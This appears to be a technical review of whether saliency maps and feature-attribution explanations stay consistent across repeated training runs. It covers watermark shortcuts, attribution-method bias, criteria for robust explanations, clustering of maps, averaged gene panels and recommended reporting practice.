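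Explanations can also repeat perfectly when the model is poor. In *XAI-REFINE*, Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) predicted people's ages from brain scans that measure how closely the activity of different brain regions is linked, then checked how many claims about each model's behaviour reappeared on held-out data. All the claims about ridge regression, a linear method whose training has a single solution, reappeared, but its predictions were off by 5.8 years on average. The baseline neural network was off by 4.5 years, and 41% of the claims about it reappeared.

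### A watermark on pictures of horses

Bykov and colleagues give an example of a feature that scores high across most maps but isn't part of the object. They trained a VGG-16 network to recognise 20 kinds of object in the Pascal VOC 2007 photographs, where some horse pictures carry a watermark. They then sampled many maps from this network and computed the 5th-percentile map, their softer version of an intersection. The watermark in the bottom left corner still had a high score, which means it scored high in about 95% of the sampled maps.

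This is good evidence about the network, which appears to recognise horses partly by the watermark. Researchers call such behaviour a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its master's reactions. Anyone deciding whether to use the network would want to know about it. But a scientist using the network to learn what distinguishes horses from other animals would be misled, because the watermark is not a feature of horses. Averaging the saliency maps would keep the watermark too.

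In a second picture, the maps also agreed on the rider. It is less clear that relying on the rider is an error, because riders also accompany horses outside this collection. That depends on whether the network will have to recognise horses without riders.

All these maps came from one trained network, so their agreement does not show that other training runs would use the watermark. Many probably would, since they would learn from the same photographs. A direct test would change the pictures instead of the seed. The network uses the watermark if pasting it onto a picture of a car raises the score for "horse", and depends on it if removing it from horse pictures lowers accuracy.

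### Bias that persists across seeds

Saliency maps from different runs can also agree because of the attribution method. XRAI's maps of chest X-rays, for example, were consistent across runs even though XRAI failed the weight-randomisation test.

Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for this kind of bias by giving language models a task with nothing to learn. In one version, each text consisted of 20 periods and commas in random order and had a random label. They fine-tuned ten copies each of BERT and ModernBERT with different seeds, applied six attribution methods, and recorded which position each method ranked highest in each test text. Without bias, each of the 20 positions would rank highest in about 5% of the texts.

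With ModernBERT, input gradients strongly favoured the first position. Integrated Gradients was more even across positions but favoured periods over commas. Both methods explained the same networks, so this difference comes from the methods.

To separate the sources of bias, Kamp and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. They apply it in three ways:

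- The distance between pairs of runs shows how much the preferences of one method vary with the seed.
- The distance between the pooled choices of all ten runs and an even distribution shows the bias that persists across seeds.
- The distance between one method's pooled choices and those of the other methods shows what is specific to that method.

The pooled figure cannot show whether a persistent bias comes from the attribution method or from the networks, which all started from the same pre-trained weights. Comparing methods helps because a preference of the networks should appear with every method. However, the comparison measures disagreement, not error. If five methods shared a bias and the sixth had none, the sixth would look the most unusual. In these experiments the most unusual method was also the most biased, both on the artificial texts and on a real task, detecting causal relations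 in English sentences.

Pooling can also hide bias. If each of twenty runs always chose a single position, and no two runs chose the same one, the pooled choices would be perfectly even, although every run would be as biased as possible. The distances between runs would reveal this bias. In the study, these distances were larger than random choices would produce for every combination of model, method and dataset, so each seed added its own bias.

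The networks performed at chance level, but they may still have responded to the first position for arbitrary reasons, so their shared preference for it doesn't prove that the attribution method is wrong. Because the task could not have taught them this preference, their agreement still shows that the third step of the argument can fail completely.

### Criteria for robust explanations

Schuster and Boge propose two criteria that demand more than agreement. The first, explanatory robustness, requires different attribution methods with the same goal to give the same explanation of the same model, and different explanations of different models. But several methods could agree and all be wrong. Each method must therefore also meet a second criterion, explanation method robustness. Let D(f, f′) measure how different two models are, and let d(X(f), X(f′)) measure how different the method's explanations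 of them are. For suitable tolerances, the second criterion requires that

if D(f, f′) < ε, then d(X(f), X(f′)) < δ

if D(f, f′) > ε′, then d(X(f), X(f′)) > δ′

The first condition requires similar explanations for similar models. The second rules out methods whose explanations agree regardless of the model. For example, a method that only traced the outlines in a picture would meet the first condition but fail the second, because it would produce the same map for a trained network and a random one.

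Applying the first condition to repeated runs requires deciding when two runs are similar. Schuster and Boge suggest comparing the models' output distributions. By that measure, two runs are similar if their outputs on a test set are nearly the same, and a method that gives them different maps fails the condition. But Black and colleagues proved that networks can agree on every label and still have unrelated gradients, in which case different gradient maps are correct. The measure would be more informative if it also compared the networks' outputs on slightly altered copies of each image, because gradients describe how the output responds to small changes.

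*The Explainability Illusion* covers the opposite case, in which the networks' outputs are the same and only the maps differ. It studies patch decoding, which applies a vision transformer's final classification step to each image patch separately and maps the resulting scores. The paper proves that a small transformer can compute exactly the same outputs with many different sets of weights. The decoded map tends to highlight the object with some of these sets and the background with others. D is zero for any measure based on outputs, so patch decoding fails the first condition. Input gradients and Integrated Gradients would pass here because they depend only on the function the network computes.

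Schuster and Boge regard their criteria as necessary but not sufficient. Their study is conceptual and does not test how often explanations that meet the criteria are correct, which they leave to future experiments.

### Noise or several solutions

Runs can also disagree for more than one reason. Their saliency maps may scatter around a single pattern, or they may fall into groups with different patterns. Averaging more runs reduces the scatter, but it blends the groups' patterns into one map.

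The average map alone doesn't show whether the runs highlight different features or the same features with noise. Suppose half of the runs highlight only a church's tower and the other half only its door. The average map shows both, and its cosine similarity with each single map is 0.71 (1 would mean the same pattern and 0 no relation). Now suppose every run highlights both the tower and the door, with random noise as large as the signal. Each single map again has a similarity of about 0.71 with the average of many runs. Comparing the runs in pairs distinguishes the two cases, because the similarities are either 1 or 0 in the first case and all about 0.5 in the second.

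For larger sets of maps, Bykov and colleagues use spectral clustering. They reduce the maps to a coarser resolution, link each map to its nearest neighbours, and look for groups with few links between them. A matrix computed from the links has one eigenvalue of zero for each completely separate group and eigenvalues close to zero for nearly separate groups. The number of groups is the number of eigenvalues before the first large jump. If there is no clear jump, this number is partly arbitrary. The average of each group's maps shows its pattern, and the group's share of all the maps shows how common that pattern is.

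This procedure produced the seven clusters of saliency maps for one picture of trousers. Because the maps came from dropout, they are not evidence that separate training runs find seven solutions. The maps showed the size of each gradient but not its sign, so patterns that differed only in sign would have counted as the same. A researcher with separate runs could split them into random halves and cluster each half, and groups that appear in both halves are more likely to be real.

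The transformers in *The Explainability Illusion* came from separate training runs. They learned to match 20 × 20 pixel images of a small object on random noise with vectors, much as larger models learn to match photographs with captions. After training, the researchers compared the average patch-decoding score on the object with the average score on the background. They call a model aligned if the object scores higher in at least two thirds of the images, inverted if it does so in less than one third, and unexplainable in between. In one configuration, three seeds gave one model of each kind. Networks trained on the same task performed about equally well regardless of kind.

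Averaging an aligned map with an inverted one would cancel out much of both, and intersecting them after thresholding would leave almost nothing. Either result would suggest that the networks had learned nothing in common.

Agreement can be just as misleading with patch decoding. All 41 pre-trained image–caption models in the study had inverted maps, despite differences in size and training data. The paper includes a proof that even a network that classifies as well as possible can have an inverted map, so this agreement does not show that such models recognise an elephant by its surroundings.

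### Averages that match no model

Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, measured how much a combined explanation can differ from those of the individual models. The study used gene activity measurements instead of images, and its models differed mainly in their settings or training data, not their seeds. As with averaging saliency maps, the method averages importance scores from many models. It then reports the 50 genes with the largest averages.

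The first experiment used 10,000 logistic regression models trained to distinguish tumours from normal tissue, one for each combination of 100 strengths of regularisation (a penalty that keeps weights small) and 100 ways of splitting the data. The mean accuracy of strongly and weakly regularised models differed by only 0.21 percentage points, but the two groups ranked different genes highest. Bensmail then simulated 50 researchers who each averaged over a conventional range of regularisation strengths. For 43 of them, the reported list combined the genes typical of strong and weak regularisation more fully than any of the models in the average.

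Averaging also removed HMGCS2, a gene that one kind of model often ranked highly. The strongly regularised models ranked it among their top 50 genes in 73 of the 100 splits, but the weakly regularised models never did. It appeared in none of the 50 averaged lists.

The second experiment reconstructed a published search for biomarkers and refitted the model on 20 resamples of its patients. The averaged list of 50 genes did not closely match the list from any single refit, sharing at most 23 genes with one. No gene on the averaged list appeared in all 20 refits, so intersecting their lists would have removed all 50.

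When several features carry the same information, each model can rely on a different one, so the intersection can be empty even if every individual explanation is valid. A feature survives only if every solution in the sample uses it. Suppose two solutions are equally common and share no pixels. The intersection of five runs is then empty in 94% of cases. In the other 6%, all five runs find the same solution, so they look unanimous even though the other solution is just as common.

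To measure how well a model supports a combined explanation, Bensmail calculates

provenance(P) = maxᵢ |P ∩ Tᵢ| / |P|

where P is the reported list and Tᵢ is the list of top features from model i. The value is 0.46 for the biomarker list (23 of 50) and averaged 0.82 in the first experiment (41 of 50). For image masks, P would be the combined region and Tᵢ the mask from run i. A non-empty intersection always scores 1 because every run contains it. A high value therefore shows that at least one run supports the whole region, but not that the region includes everything the run relies on.

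Bensmail's procedure, called EvoXplain, examines the explanations as a group before summarising them. It distinguishes four situations:

- **Single:** the explanations form one group and largely agree.
- **Plural:** they form several consistent groups, each of which results from an identifiable choice in training.
- **Dispersed:** they form no groups and have little in common.
- **Indeterminate:** attribution methods give conflicting answers, or there are too few models to tell.

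Only the first situation justifies presenting one average as the explanation. In the second, each group needs its own average. The definition of "plural" does not quite fit runs that differ only in their seed, because no identifiable choice separates the groups. Researchers can check only whether the same groups reappear in new runs.

Bensmail also varied only the seed in two other tests. The boosted decision trees mostly had the same explanation. Most of the neural networks' explanations also agreed, but a minority had scores with the opposite signs. Some of this reversal may come from explaining the raw output for one class, which can change without affecting the predicted probabilities.

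A single measure of agreement can miss such a minority. If 10 of 100 maps are exact negatives of the other 90, the average similarity between pairs is 0.64. A set of moderately noisy maps with no reversals could have the same average, so looking at the individual pairs is also important.

### Averaging out the seed or reporting it

Woerl and colleagues argue for averaging because, to a researcher studying a disease, the influence of the starting weights is only noise. Showing every run would burden the reader with differences unrelated to the disease.

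The case for reporting the variation is strongest when a decision depends on one network. A loan applicant, for example, has an interest in knowing whether the bank would have given different reasons after retraining its network. Variation can also be informative about the data. Suppose half of the networks predict a disease from the shape of cells and half from their density, with equal accuracy. Averaging all the maps makes it look as if both features are needed when either is enough, so a pathologist would learn more from a separate map for each group.

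The two positions conflict less once researchers know whether the maps form one group or several. If they form one group, averaging is reasonable and the spread serves as an error bar. If they form several, the average still explains the ensemble but poorly describes how any single network works. Bensmail recommends checking this first, which requires no further training.

A third option is to keep only statements that hold for every model. Bensmail describes how Laberge and colleagues (2023) do this for rankings, placing one feature above another only if all sufficiently good models agree. For images, such a statement might be that the tower matters more than the sky in every run. This method intersects comparisons instead of pixels, so it doesn't need a threshold for each map. Like any intersection, it becomes stricter as runs are added and keeps errors that all the models share.

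### What to report about repeated runs

A reader needs five things to judge a combined map:

- **The number of runs,** including any that the researchers discarded. If 10% of runs find a different solution, five runs miss it 59% of the time, ten runs 35% and thirty runs 4%.
- **What varied and what stayed fixed.** This covers the seed, training data, settings, pre-trained weights and any random sampling in the attribution method.
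- **The vote share or the standard deviation** of each pixel, shown beside the combined map.
- **The similarities between pairs of runs.** If the maps form groups, each group needs its own map and its share of the runs.
- **At least one check that changes something other than the seed,** such as randomising the weights, editing the images or altering the training data.

Qiao and colleagues follow much of this practice in their study of brain age. They train five networks with different seeds and test each claim about the model's behaviour on all of them, for example that the predicted age rises with the strength of a certain connection. Each run supports the claim, contradicts it, is inconclusive or doesn't allow the measurement. The protocol then calculates three scores:

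- Support is the number of supporting runs divided by the number of runs that allow the measurement.
- Coverage is the share of all runs that allow the measurement.
- Stability describes how closely the measured values agree.

A claim's reproducibility is the lowest of three scores, two of which are support and coverage. If four of five runs allow the measurement, coverage is 0.8. If three of those four support the claim, support is 0.75, so reproducibility is at most 0.75. The protocol keeps the result from every run, so a reader can check the individual results as well as the summary.

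An explanation that is stable across runs may describe a shortcut that every run learned, so Qiao and colleagues also test whether each claim is faithful to the model. Depending on the claim, they either alter the input and observe the prediction, or randomise the weights or the input. The table shows how often claims reappeared on new people and in newly trained networks, and how often altering a feature changed the prediction as claimed.

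| Protocol | Claims | Share that reappeared | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 33 | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| Several runs combined | 32 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Several runs with all checks | 29 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Combining runs made a large difference, but the further gain from the checks is harder to interpret. Even if none of the three removed claims had reappeared, removing them from the 32 could raise the share only from 0.45 to about 0.50. The values in the last row are also identical to those of the study's final model, which the researchers had retrained to bring its explanations closer to the scientific literature. Part of the gain therefore probably comes from the retraining.

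*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) shows how altering the training data can add information to a comparison between runs. Its method, OSCAR, tests whether a classifier relies on a shortcut. In one experiment, a network learned to recognise blond hair from 10,000 photographs of faces. All but 25 of the blond people were women, and all but 25 of the others were men. A second network learned the same task from roughly balanced data, and a third learned to predict gender.

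OSCAR correlates the hair classifier's ranking of image regions with the gender predictor's, after controlling for the balanced network's ranking. This partial correlation was 0.96 for one architecture and 0.85 for another, so the hair classifier seemed to rely on much the same regions as the gender predictor. Achara and colleagues treat this as correlational evidence and do not assume that the balanced network is free of shortcuts.

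As more blond men and dark-haired women were added to the training data, the partial correlation fell and eventually became negative. In a similar experiment with chest X-rays, it fell towards zero. In both experiments, accuracy rose for the worst-served group. Retraining with new seeds alone would not have exposed the shortcut, because the correlations were stable across seeds.
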